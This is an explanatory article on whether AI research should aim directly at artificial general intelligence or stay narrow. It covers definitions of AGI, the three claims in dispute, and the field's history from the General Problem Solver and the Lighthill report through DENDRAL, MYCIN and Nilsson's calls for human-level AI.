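# Whether to pursue artificial general intelligence directly or keep AI research narrow

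## General and narrow AI, and the three claims in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as proving a theorem, playing chess or holding a conversation. For most of the field's history, researchers have disagreed about what to aim for. Some want to build a machine with the broad competence of a person. Others build programs for particular jobs, and either leave the larger aim to a later generation or reject it. The disagreement involves science, careers, funding and, increasingly, danger. It is hard for outsiders to follow because people use its main terms in several senses and often conflate three separate claims.

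### General, human-level and narrow AI

A narrow AI system handles one task or one small family of tasks. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, is a typical case. Its builders interviewed expert diagnosticians and turned what they heard into rules, so that the program could identify bacterial infections of the blood from a description of the patient. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, MYCIN's skill approached an expert's, but only in that domain. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), if the context or specification changes a little, a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system to keep it working as well as it did.

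Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, including tasks its makers never had in mind. No undisputed example exists, but a firm might put such a system to work on its accounts and then move it to the legal department, where it would learn the job from colleagues and old files, as a new employee would, with no change to its program. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant machines that could serve in "essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise require a person's intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined it again in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Gubrud's definition stresses broad usefulness, while the book's puts more weight on learning to solve problems the system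 did not know about when it was created.

Human-level AI is the older name for roughly the same aim. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes a test for it that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005. Nilsson wanted his "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in typed conversation. Under his test, a human-level system can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do measures the field's progress.

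Most writers treat "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) objects that people are not general intelligences. In its opening story, a company unveils a human-level AI, a visitor finds tasks it cannot do, and the makers explain that most people cannot do them either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that human skill is adapted to a narrow range of natural and cultural circumstances, and that nobody has an agreed list of tasks or way to add up the scores, so "human-level" is only a "sociological comparison". This objection seems mathematically right but not very damaging in practice, because people don't need a formal theory of generality to argue about whether to build a machine that would do most of their work.

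How high a definition sets the bar matters more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, puts AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar require a machine to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, in one of the many definitions that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects. A machine could easily meet the first definition and still fall far short of Suleyman and Bhaskar's.

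Uneven abilities further complicate the verdict. Burnell and colleagues propose testing systems on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing them with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. They expect a system that falls below the median on even one faculty to struggle with some real work, however well it does on the others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly finds that the systems researchers tested against the well-educated adult in 2025 did not pass, because the standard requires parity across the whole range of abilities and theirs were uneven. Genewein and colleagues judged the models of 2026 to be already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

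### Generality by degrees

No sharp line separates narrow AI from general AI. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, played chess better than any person. But if the organisers had announced a new variant of the game on the day, children with no chess training would have easily beaten it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*. A translation system is broader because it accepts text on any subject, perhaps in dozens of languages, but it can only translate. If a user asks whether the contract it has just translated is a good deal, it translates the question instead of answering it. A language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) can translate the contract, give an opinion on the terms and write a program to track the payments.

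Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, put such differences on a scale from 0 to 5. A level 1 system masters a single task and can't transfer that skill even to closely related ones. They place AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program for the board game Go, at this level, and Deep Blue surely belongs there too. Level 2 covers a set of related tasks with a common structure. They give a Waymo self-driving car as an example, and a translation system seems to fit as well. Level 3 requires success in several domains that call on different abilities, and ChatGPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, reaches it. A level 4 system can operate across the majority of human cognitive domains, and a level 5 system across all of them. None of the four systems they profile reaches level 4.

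Breadth is also separate from skill. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe an earlier scheme by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who rate performance and generality separately. In that scheme, AlphaGo is a "Virtuoso" narrow system, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, while the language models of the time were general but only "Emerging", about as good as an unskilled person. The rating for language models is now out of date. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems had by 2026 produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow and converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The separation of the two scales has held up better, and it helps avoid the common mistake of assuming that narrow systems must be weak or that narrow research must be easy.

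### Two meanings of strong and weak AI

The terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" cause more confusion because they have two quite different meanings. The philosopher John Searle introduced them in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He defined weak AI as the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind, and strong AI as the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. He argued against the strong claim with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The rules are so good that his written answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

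Nilsson (2010), in a history of the field, reports Searle's definitions, disputes his argument, and then uses the terms differently. In Nilsson's usage, weak AI means programs that aid human thought, and strong AI means the attempt to mechanise human-level intelligence. This distinction is about what researchers are trying to build, whereas Searle's is about whether the result would have a mind. A system could therefore meet one definition of strong AI without meeting the other. If a machine did every job in the economy, it would achieve strong AI in Nilsson's sense, but Searle could still deny that it understood anything. Searle's own target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. If that program had truly understood the stories, it would have been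 strong AI in Searle's sense while remaining as narrow as MYCIN. The dispute over research aims concerns Nilsson's distinction, so it does not depend on whether Searle's argument is right.

### Three claims

Nilsson complains in the same book that worry about respectability had pushed researchers towards weak AI, and adds that a machine with the abilities of the human brain would be "well worth the risk". Readers can easily read in a third claim that the passage does not make, which is that nobody will build such a machine without trying to. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

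The descriptive claim is that researchers avoid general intelligence out of caution, meaning fear for their reputations, funding or careers. But a researcher could also avoid it because no promising method exists. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, who belong to the small research community devoted to AGI, hold that AI "all but abandoned" its core subject, but they blame "many non-obvious causes" and call these perhaps understandable. Whether the claim is true also depends on the date. Genewein and colleagues observe that within a decade human-level AGI went from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations, so a complaint that was fair in 2005 could be plainly false in 2026.

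The causal claim is that general AI will arise only if someone aims at it, not as a by-product of narrow work. The normative claim is that someone should aim at it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* rejects the normative claim in its title, but a reader could agree with that title and still accept everything Nilsson said about timidity.

Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Only the descriptive claim is true if researchers avoid general intelligence for fear of looking foolish, but narrow systems grow broader until one becomes general, and the result is a disaster nobody should have pursued. Only the causal claim is true if researchers stay away for sound scientific reasons, narrow work leads nowhere near general AI, and general AI would be too dangerous to want. The normative claim can also be true alone. Even if researchers are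 bold enough and narrow work would reach general AI about as soon as a direct attempt, it could still be right for someone to aim for it, on the grounds that people who build something on purpose are more likely to understand it than people who stumble on it.

An enthusiast who accepts the causal claim therefore has a reason to start work on general AI. Someone who fears general AI may find the claim reassuring, since the world could avoid the danger by not trying to build it. If the claim is false, abstaining from AGI projects will not be enough, and narrow projects will need watching too.

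### Two readings of the causal claim

On one reading, the causal claim is trivially true, because somebody has to build the first general AI, and whoever finishes it will presumably have been trying to build something like it by the end. The same holds for any invention, so this reading gives no guidance about where to put research money. On the substantive reading, work on narrow systems would not lead to general AI, or would lead there only much later than a direct attempt. This claim could be wrong, and it needs an estimate of the delay, because a two-year delay and a fifty-year delay call for different decisions.

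The case for the substantive reading starts from a definition of general intelligence. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), an early plan for what its subtitle calls the direct path to AGI, defines it as the domain-independent skills that let a system acquire knowledge of particular domains, or "the ability to learn anything". If that is correct, a narrow project that codes knowledge of one domain into a program by hand gives it the product of intelligence but not the ability to learn. Even a thousand such programs together would not make a general one. Chess seems to be an example. A chess program needs fast ways to search through positions, and these are not much help to a machine that has to learn bookkeeping.

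However, useful systems keep running into exceptions, and each repair makes them a little broader. A driving program that can plan a route will eventually have to handle a ferry timetable, then a cancelled sailing, then a message to the hotel. If generality comes in degrees, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold, ordinary commercial pressure might make a system much more general without anyone aiming for full generality. How far this would go is uncertain, since the pressure may end when customers won't pay for more abilities. Few car buyers, for example, will pay extra for a car that can read Latin.

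The relevant evidence is who built the most general systems, what they were trying to achieve, and how much they borrowed from colleagues working on narrower problems. This evidence can show whether a direct attempt succeeded, but it is much weaker on how long the indirect route would have taken, because there is only one history to observe.

### Feasibility and safety

Nilsson sorts critics of AI by whether they talk about what it cannot do or what it should not do. Objections to pursuing general AI directly divide in much the same way: some concern feasibility and others safety.

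Objections to the feasibility of AGI vary in strength. The social critic Theodore Roszak held that it was "ruled out in principle" for computers to equal the mind, except in limited applications. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a narrower claim than the one people often remember: programs that apply rules to symbols would not produce intelligence, though a device that worked exactly like a brain could in principle behave intelligently. Genewein and colleagues also question methods, but more mildly, since they think present ones may or may not be enough for AGI. Evidence against a method is therefore only weak evidence against the aim. A failed project shows that one approach did not work, at that time and with that much computing power. Whether systems become broader as they improve, and whether skill gained in one area carries over to others, would be better evidence. A working AGI would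 refute Roszak's objection, but it would not show that a direct attempt had been sensible thirty years earlier.

Safety objections mix moral judgements with predictions. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can, a moral claim that no experiment could settle. The physician and essayist Lewis Thomas feared machines that would "take over and run the place", which is at least partly a forecast. Whether such a forecast is right depends partly on whether developers can foresee how a system will behave, keep it within the limits they set and notice when it goes wrong, and on whether these tasks get easier or harder as systems grow more capable and more general.

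When a machine does something the sceptics thought impossible, it weakens the case that general AI is infeasible but makes the warnings about danger more pressing. Yet the two kinds of objection can also support each other. Nilsson, who wanted researchers to try for human-level AI, thought the real danger lay in giving machines tasks before they were competent to do them.

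## 1956–1995: from general problem solvers to specialised programs

AI research began with the aim of building general intelligence. In August 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues asked for money to bring ten researchers to Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) rested on the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in one summer.

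They also believed that the main obstacle was their own inability to write good enough programs, not the weakness of the computers. This looks odd now because, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, only a handful of digital computers existed, and none had more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory, far less than a single photograph takes up on a phone. Since they thought the field was short of ideas rather than hardware, they tried to work out the general method of thinking and write it down as a program.

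### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon tried to write a program that could solve many kinds of problems, the General Problem Solver (GPS). *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) first described it in December 1958, and the three presented it at a conference in Paris the next year. According to Nilsson, they meant GPS to be both a working program and a theory of how people solve problems.

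The Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, shows how the method works. It has three pegs, and a large, a medium and a small disc are stacked on the left one, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move all three to the right peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

GPS compares the present state with the goal and lists the differences. Here all three discs are on the wrong peg. The programmer has ranked differences involving larger discs as more serious, so GPS starts with the large disc. It then searches a table for an operator (a permitted action) that reduces this difference, and finds "move the large disc to the right peg". Every operator has conditions, and this one requires that nothing sits on the large disc and that the right peg holds no smaller disc. The medium and small discs are on top of the large one, so GPS sets a subgoal of first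 moving them to the middle peg.

GPS handles the subgoal in the same way as the goal. The most serious difference is now the medium disc, which has the small one on top of it, so GPS sets a further subgoal of getting the small disc out of the way. Nothing blocks the small disc, so GPS moves it to the right peg, then moves the medium disc to the middle peg and puts the small disc on top of it. GPS then returns to its original goal and moves the large disc to the right peg. The same procedure removes the two remaining differences in three moves. The whole solution takes seven moves, the fewest possible.

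Newell and Simon called this means–ends analysis. The procedure is not specific to discs. Nilsson explains it with a boy called Sammy, who is at home and should be at school. The difference is his location, and driving would reduce it, but driving requires a working car. The car's battery is dead, so the program sets the subgoal of getting a new one, finds that calling a mechanic would achieve this, and checks that it has the phone number. With a suitable table, the same program could in principle handle logic, puzzles and getting Sammy to school, which is why Newell and Simon called it general.

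However, a person had to supply a new table for each kind of problem, and much of the intelligence was in the table. In the Tower of Hanoi, the advice to deal with the largest disc first nearly solves the puzzle, and whoever gives that advice already understands the puzzle. GPS solved a number of logical problems and puzzles and influenced a good deal of later work, but Nilsson reports that it did not last long, either as a problem solver or as a theory of human thought.

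### Combinatorial explosion

When the table is a poor guide, the program has to search, and searching soon takes too long as solutions get longer. Suppose ten actions are available at every step and the solution is twelve steps long. There are then 10^12, or a trillion, sequences to try, and a computer that checks a million sequences a second needs about twelve days. If the solution is fifteen steps long, there are 10^15 sequences, and the same computer needs about thirty-two years.

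Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further in the same time. Advice that lets the program rule out eight of the ten actions at each step helps much more. It reduces a twelve-step problem to 2^12, or 4,096, sequences, which the original computer can check in a few thousandths of a second.

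AI researchers call such advice a heuristic, but the most powerful heuristics tend to work for only one kind of problem. "Deal with the largest disc first" doesn't help in chess, or in getting Sammy to school.

Adding knowledge to a general program also slows it down, unless it has some way to tell which knowledge is relevant. A program that reasons by combining facts has 4,950 pairs to consider if it holds a hundred facts, and almost 50 million if it holds ten thousand. Most of these pairs are irrelevant to the question. This slowdown was probably a deeper problem for general AI than the length of solutions, because a machine with the broad competence of a person would need to know an enormous number of things.

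The Dartmouth proposal noted that trying every possible answer in order is inefficient, but the founders wrongly expected to find general ways around this problem soon. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and one would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty-nine years after the prediction, with methods that were of little use for anything except chess.

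### Military money and the Mansfield Amendment

The disappointing results coincided with a change in what governments would pay for. In the United States, much of the money for AI came from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the department from paying for basic research without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military purpose. In 1972 the agency added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA.

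Nilsson was then at the Stanford Research Institute, where his group had built Shakey, a wheeled robot that planned its own way between rooms and pushed boxes. DARPA declined to pay for a successor, so the group persuaded it to fund a "computer-based consultant" instead, a program that would guide a person through a practical job. Nilsson says this was much the same research on planning and vision, except that a human carried out the plan in place of the robot.

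This is one participant's memory of one laboratory, but it bears on the claim that researchers avoided general intelligence out of caution. Nilsson's colleagues described their work as they did because their sponsor wanted applications, not because they had become cautious. Relabelling can eventually change the work itself, though, because a group that promises a consultant has to deliver one, and its students will learn to build consultants.

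### The Lighthill report

The challenge was more direct in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded most university science, was getting more and more applications for AI grants and wanted an outsider's opinion. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for work on fluid flow, who spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers. The council published his survey with replies from specialists in a volume known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

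Lighthill divided AI into categories A, B and C. Category A was advanced automation, in which machines replace people for a specific purpose, such as reading printed characters or working out a chemical's structure. Category C was the use of computer models to study the central nervous system. Category B was meant to link the two. It consisted of robots, including some programs he counted as robots, which imitated human abilities such as language, hand–eye coordination and common-sense problem solving without doing a useful job. They usually operated in a tiny world, such as a chessboard or a table with coloured blocks on it. Most work aimed at general intelligence fell into category B.

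In his 1973 report on AI, the mathematician James Lighthill thought that category A (advanced automation) and category C (computer-based study of the central nervous system) had achieved respectable results, though fewer than their researchers had hoped. He judged category B (building robots, as a bridge between A and C) much more harshly. Robots needed large amounts of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of quite different shapes. The best chess programs played like English county club players, and even that skill came mainly from human knowledge about how to evaluate a position. Programs for general problem solving had always been disappointing on real problems. Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion for all these failures and concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever", although some of his correspondents still expected an all-purpose intelligence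 to arrive in the 1980s. He also speculated, tentatively, that men built robots to compensate for being unable to bear children, which probably made AI researchers less receptive to his report.

The hardest case for Lighthill was a program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Users could type ordinary English to tell it to stack simulated blocks or to ask what it had done earlier, and it would query ambiguous commands. Lighthill admired it greatly and devoted a postscript to it. But it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about blocks on a table, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the method from being extended to a much wider subject.

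Lighthill made no costed recommendations, although people often remember the report as a recommendation to stop AI research. He supported continued work in A and C. He predicted that over the next twenty-five years A would grow closer to engineering and C to biology, while B would lose prestige and then money, until the field split apart. A forecast like that from an adviser to the main funding body has much the same effect as a recommendation. Nilsson writes that British AI research shrank substantially, and that one casualty was the robot FREDDY at Edinburgh, where Donald Michie ran the work. Michie later complained that good work by young people had been "stigmatised as bad science". An overview published with the report says the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. The next major British effort followed a review meeting in September 1982 and funded "intelligent knowledge-based systems",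 which were programs built on specialist knowledge.

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, objected in the same volume that Lighthill had defined category B so that it was bound to look bad. He argued that if B's only purpose was to help A and C, it had no value when it failed to help them. Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, aimed at finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour.

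In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy made a similar objection in more detail. He held that AI's main scientific task was to study problem solving independently of both applications and brains, and that Lighthill's scheme had no place for such study. For example, playing chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. He also wrote that the field had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics were usually meant to reduce it.

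Their exchange about aircraft covered much of the dispute over narrow and general machines. Lighthill had pointed to an automatic landing system, built with conventional control engineering, that landed large aircraft more safely than people did. McCarthy replied that the system had radio signals giving its exact position and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. To land on an unprepared dirt strip, a machine would have to find the strip by sight, tell it apart from the roads, and notice cows and potholes. A specialised device does very well when people can arrange its surroundings to suit it, and the case for general intelligence is strongest in places that people cannot prepare in this way.

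McCarthy also conceded that the inventors of GPS had published predictions that turned out to be wrong, and he asked the inventors of future general schemes to be more guarded. He complained that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how. But he still thought one of these general schemes would most likely prove adequate eventually.

McCarthy and Sutherland seem right about what category B was for, and Lighthill seems largely right about what it had achieved. His forecasts have a mixed record. He reported a general belief that nobody in the twentieth century would build a highly general system able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge, and nobody did. He was too gloomy about speech recognition, where he thought learning techniques would work only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. A few years later HARPY, a DARPA-funded system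 from Carnegie Mellon University, correctly interpreted over 95% of 100 test sentences with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. But it needed more than a minute of computing for each second of speech, and every sentence had to be a question or request about a database of AI papers. That restriction fits Lighthill's observation that programs succeeded when their builders put in detailed knowledge of a small subject.

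### DENDRAL and the case for knowledge

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, had come to much the same view from inside the field. In 1965 he moved to Stanford, where he met the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and began work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules. That work began four years before the Mansfield Amendment and eight before the Lighthill report, so the move towards specialised programs can't have been only a response to changes in funding.

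A chemist may know which atoms a molecule contains without knowing how they are joined. To find out, the chemist can use a mass spectrometer, which breaks the molecules in a sample into fragments and sorts the fragments by mass. Lederberg already had a procedure that listed every possible ring-free arrangement of a given set of atoms. The list could be extremely long, so he, Feigenbaum and the philosopher Bruce Buchanan added rules that experienced chemists used to exclude most of the arrangements.

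One of the rules that Nilsson reproduces detects ketones, compounds in which a carbon atom bonded to an oxygen sits between two other groups of atoms. For a molecule of mass M, the rule checks for two peaks in the data whose masses add up to M + 28, with further high peaks 28 below each of them. The carbon and oxygen together have a mass of 28. A ketone tends to break on one side of this pair or the other, so both kinds of fragment contain the pair, and adding their masses counts it twice. Butanone, for example, has a mass of 72 and breaks into fragments of 43 and 57, which add up to 100. A general program could not work this out from logic alone, though a chemistry student can learn it in a few minutes.

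One compound with an eighteen-carbon chain had 14,715,813 possible structures. The mass spectrum cut this to 1,284,792, and data from nuclear magnetic resonance, a different way of examining molecules, cut it to one. The example is slightly weaker evidence for rules like the one for ketones than it first appears, since the mass spectrum alone left over a million candidates. But the program needed knowledge of how to interpret data from both instruments. Lighthill, who disliked much of the other AI work he reviewed, called DENDRAL an excellent example of successful work.

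Feigenbaum concluded from this that a program's power to solve problems comes mainly from what it knows about the subject and only secondarily from its method of reasoning. AI systems must therefore be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". He later called this the knowledge principle. Work on GPS had taken the opposite approach, concentrating on the method and leaving the knowledge to whoever filled in the table. Nilsson writes that the principle drew the field towards specific, highly constrained problems and away from the general mechanisms of intelligence.

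### MYCIN's test against physicians

MYCIN, the Stanford program for infections described earlier, applied the same approach to medicine, using several hundred rules. One was that if an organism was rod-shaped, did not take up a certain stain and grew without oxygen, there was moderate evidence that it belonged to the group *Bacteroides*. MYCIN started with the question of which organism was responsible and worked backwards through its rules, prompting the doctor for the facts they required. It then combined the evidence and recommended drugs.

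In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN's advice on ten cases of meningitis. MYCIN and nine human prescribers, including five specialists from the Stanford faculty, each chose a treatment for every case. Eight outside experts on meningitis then rated the choices without knowing which came from the computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% of each faculty specialist's.

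The blinding made this a much better test than most AI programs of the time faced, since the judges could not favour MYCIN for its novelty or penalise it for being a machine. But with ten cases and eight judges, there were only 80 ratings for each prescriber, and MYCIN beat the best specialist by two, so it is safer to say that it matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. The low scores for all prescribers also show how much experts disagree about treatment. The test covered only one kind of infection, used written cases, and began after someone had already decided that infection was the problem.

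A later experiment came closer to testing the knowledge principle. Researchers at Stanford removed all the medical rules from MYCIN and kept the part that did the reasoning, which they called EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". It could not diagnose anything on its own, but when others added rules about lung function, it became a program for interpreting breathing tests. The reasoning method was therefore general and reusable, as Newell and Simon had hoped, but it contributed very little to the program's performance, as Feigenbaum had argued.

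According to the knowledge principle, a capable machine must know a great deal. The principle does not specify how the machine should get that knowledge, so it does not settle whether general AI needs a direct attempt. Feigenbaum's teams entered the knowledge by hand, one subject at a time. A machine that could acquire knowledge for itself could satisfy the principle and also be general. McCarthy told Lighthill that most AI researchers thought building such a machine had to wait until they better understood how to represent knowledge in a program, which was a reasonable view in 1973.

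### Where expert systems broke

Programs like MYCIN became known as expert systems, and companies built many of them in the 1980s. They were often useful, but they had weaknesses that better rules did not fix.

In 1984 McCarthy described what would happen if someone entered into MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. It would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would deal with the bacteria, but cholera kills through loss of fluid, and the patient might well be dead by then. MYCIN had no rules about fluids and no concept of death. The example is a little unfair, because its builders had not designed MYCIN for gut infections and any doctor would know to treat the dehydration. The more serious problem is that its output did not indicate that the case was outside its area of competence.

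Expert systems were also expensive to build and maintain. Interviewing specialists could take months, and specialists often cannot explain how they do what they do. A doctor, for example, may see that a child is seriously ill before being able to say why. The rules then had to be updated as drugs, products and regulations changed. Little carried over from one project to the next except a reasoning program with no domain knowledge, such as EMYCIN, so a company had to interview specialists again for each new system.

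Despite its scores, MYCIN never went into routine use in hospitals. Doctors would have had to type in the details of each case by hand, and nobody had settled who would be responsible if the advice was wrong. These practical obstacles had little to do with how general the program was, so the fact that hospitals didn't adopt it is weak evidence against narrow AI.

Some researchers kept the general aim. In the early 1980s Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar as a single set of mechanisms for every kind of task. Like GPS, it set a subgoal when it got stuck, but it also stored the solution as a new rule so that it would not get stuck in the same place again. Douglas Lenat took the opposite approach with Cyc, which he started in 1984. He accepted that knowledge mattered most and set out to have people write down all of common sense, such as the fact that dead patients do not recover,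 for other programs to use. By 1995 his team had spent about a hundred person-years on it. Both projects aimed directly at general abilities, but neither had produced anything close to human-level intelligence by then, which counts against the idea that the field lacked only a direct attempt.

### Whether to imitate people at all

Brooks writes that all AI researchers, even those doing narrow work, were ultimately interested in general human intelligence. In his account, the field had divided into specialities such as vision, planning and language because no one could keep up with all of it, and researchers worked with toy blocks because they could make progress there on problems that mattered for human-level intelligence.

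In 1995 Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford presented *Turing Test Considered Harmful* at the field's main international conference, arguing that AI researchers should give up the goal of passing the Turing test. They thought the test was a badly designed experiment, because a machine either fools the judge or fails, so researchers cannot use it to measure partial progress. It also rewards trickery, and they wrote that researchers would have to build "an artificial con artist" to pass it. One program that won a public competition made deliberate typing errors and then corrected them at the speed of a human typist.

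Hayes and Ford's larger argument was that a perfect imitation of a person would be of little use, because human minds are plentiful and people can already produce more. They thought the most valuable programs were valuable because they were unlike people. Critics called expert systems brittle for working only in their intended domain, but Hayes and Ford replied that nobody criticises other machines for doing only their intended job. They looked forward to owning several "useful idiot savants", such as one to look after the lawn and another to prepare the tax return.

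They compared AI with the history of flight. For centuries inventors copied birds, giving their machines feathers, beaks and flapping wings. This was sensible while nobody knew which features mattered. But progress came, they argued, when engineers stopped imitating nature and set clear functional goals. The Wright brothers separated the problems of lift, power-to-weight ratio and control, and solved them one at a time. Experiments with artificial wings then revealed the principle of the airfoil, which is hard to see in a bird's wing because its shape is so complicated. Aeroplanes now fly at three times the speed of sound, and nobody thinks aviation has failed because they cannot land on a branch.

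This is a strong argument against imitating people, but a much weaker one against building general intelligence. The Wright brothers divided their problem into parts in order to build a whole machine that could fly. They aimed at flight in general from the start, rather than at a device for crossing one particular field. Hayes and Ford wanted AI to look for general principles of thought that would apply to both computers and nervous systems, which is close to how McCarthy had described the field's purpose to Lighthill.

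Their defence of brittle machines is also more convincing for lawnmowers than for programs that give advice. A mower's owner can see where the lawn ends, but a doctor who consults a program about an unusual case may not be able to see where its knowledge ends, and the program gives no warning. Human minds may be plentiful, but expert systems had shown how much work it takes to transfer what people know into a machine one subject at a time. A machine that could learn a new job would avoid much of that work, whether or not it could pass for a person. Nilsson, who complained that same year about the turn to specialised programs, later proposed his employment test with roughly this kind of machine in mind.

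## 1983–2009: founders of the field complain that it has grown too cautious

For more than twenty-five years, Nilsson complained about the drift towards specialised programs. He spent twenty-three years at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where he worked on Shakey and helped develop PROSPECTOR, an expert system for finding minerals. So he was criticising a kind of work he had done himself, and he never asked anyone to stop doing it.

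### The computer individual

In 1983, as expert systems were becoming a business, Nilsson was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society for AI researchers in the United States. His presidential address, *Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001*, proposed a project to build a "computer individual" that would have a continuing existence.

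The programs of the period ran only long enough to work on a problem. MYCIN, for example, retained nothing from one meningitis patient that it could use with the next. A computer individual would run for years and keep what it learned.

Nilsson also wanted AI programs to store most of their knowledge as statements, with links to special procedures where a problem needed them. For example, an office robot that stores the statement that the lift is broken can use it to plan a route, answer a visitor's question and explain why the post is late. If a programmer instead writes the fact into the instructions for planning routes, the robot can use it only for that task.

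He argued that the project would stimulate research. This is a weaker claim than saying that nobody would reach general intelligence without it.

### General programs that use narrow ones

Nilsson (1995) set out the complaint more fully in *Eye on the Prize*, where he called the specialised programs that had taken over the field "performance programs". He believed the field was starting to move back towards general competence, and that the new general programs would use the specialised ones as tools. He called such systems "habile", meaning that they could learn to use tools as people do.

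A courier with forty parcels uses a route planner, which compares routes far better than she can. But she knows when to ignore it, and if it sends her over a bridge that closed last week, she changes the order of the stops. MYCIN needed a user like her, who would have noticed what its advice on cholera left out.

On this view, a general program can use good narrow ones, so the two kinds of research need not compete. Nilsson later described the article as a call for more work on general systems in addition to work on tools. His picture of how the two would fit together has held up well, since language models now routinely call calculators, search engines and other programs.

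His timing was worse. Thirteen years later, in a Stanford lecture called *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), he listed AI's techniques and the fields using them, from genomics to geology. He then said that little work was being done towards human-level AI, and asked why. The lecture ended with a graph, credited to a question from his former SRI colleague Peter Hart, that showed AI's progress in human ages. It put AI at the level of a 40-year-old diagnostician around 1970, a 20-year-old "hot-rod driver" by 2005, and a ten-year-old child at a date marked with two question marks. The joke is a fair summary of the record up to then, because programs had first matched people at skills that take years of training and were still nowhere near what most children can do.

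### What exactly will the robot do?

Part of Nilsson's explanation concerned money. He recalled that when researchers proposed general-purpose robots, sponsors wanted to know what exactly the robot would do.

A challenge he set in 1996 shows why this was so awkward. He asked for a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building with no special equipment for robots. It would have to do, or learn to do, any task the occupants might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and moving parts, and work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. He expected some of these tasks to be ones its programmers had not anticipated. A proposal for such a robot can't list its tasks in advance, because a robot that did only the listed tasks would fail the challenge. Applicants could accurately tell sponsors that the robot would do whatever people asked, but that would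 not help much with a grant application.

SRI had once found a way around this. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) recounts that SRI's proposal of January 1965 offered the military "reconnaissance applications". Charles Rosen, who was behind the proposal, really wanted a test bed that would bring all the branches of AI together in one machine. The proposal called the machine an "automaton", and Hart suggests that this may have been because "robot" sounded like science fiction. If so, researchers were already worrying about respectability in one of the field's most ambitious periods, but the worry changed only what they called the machine. Relabelling stopped working once DARPA moved its money to knowledge-based systems and speech recognition, and SRI shifted its work to those areas.

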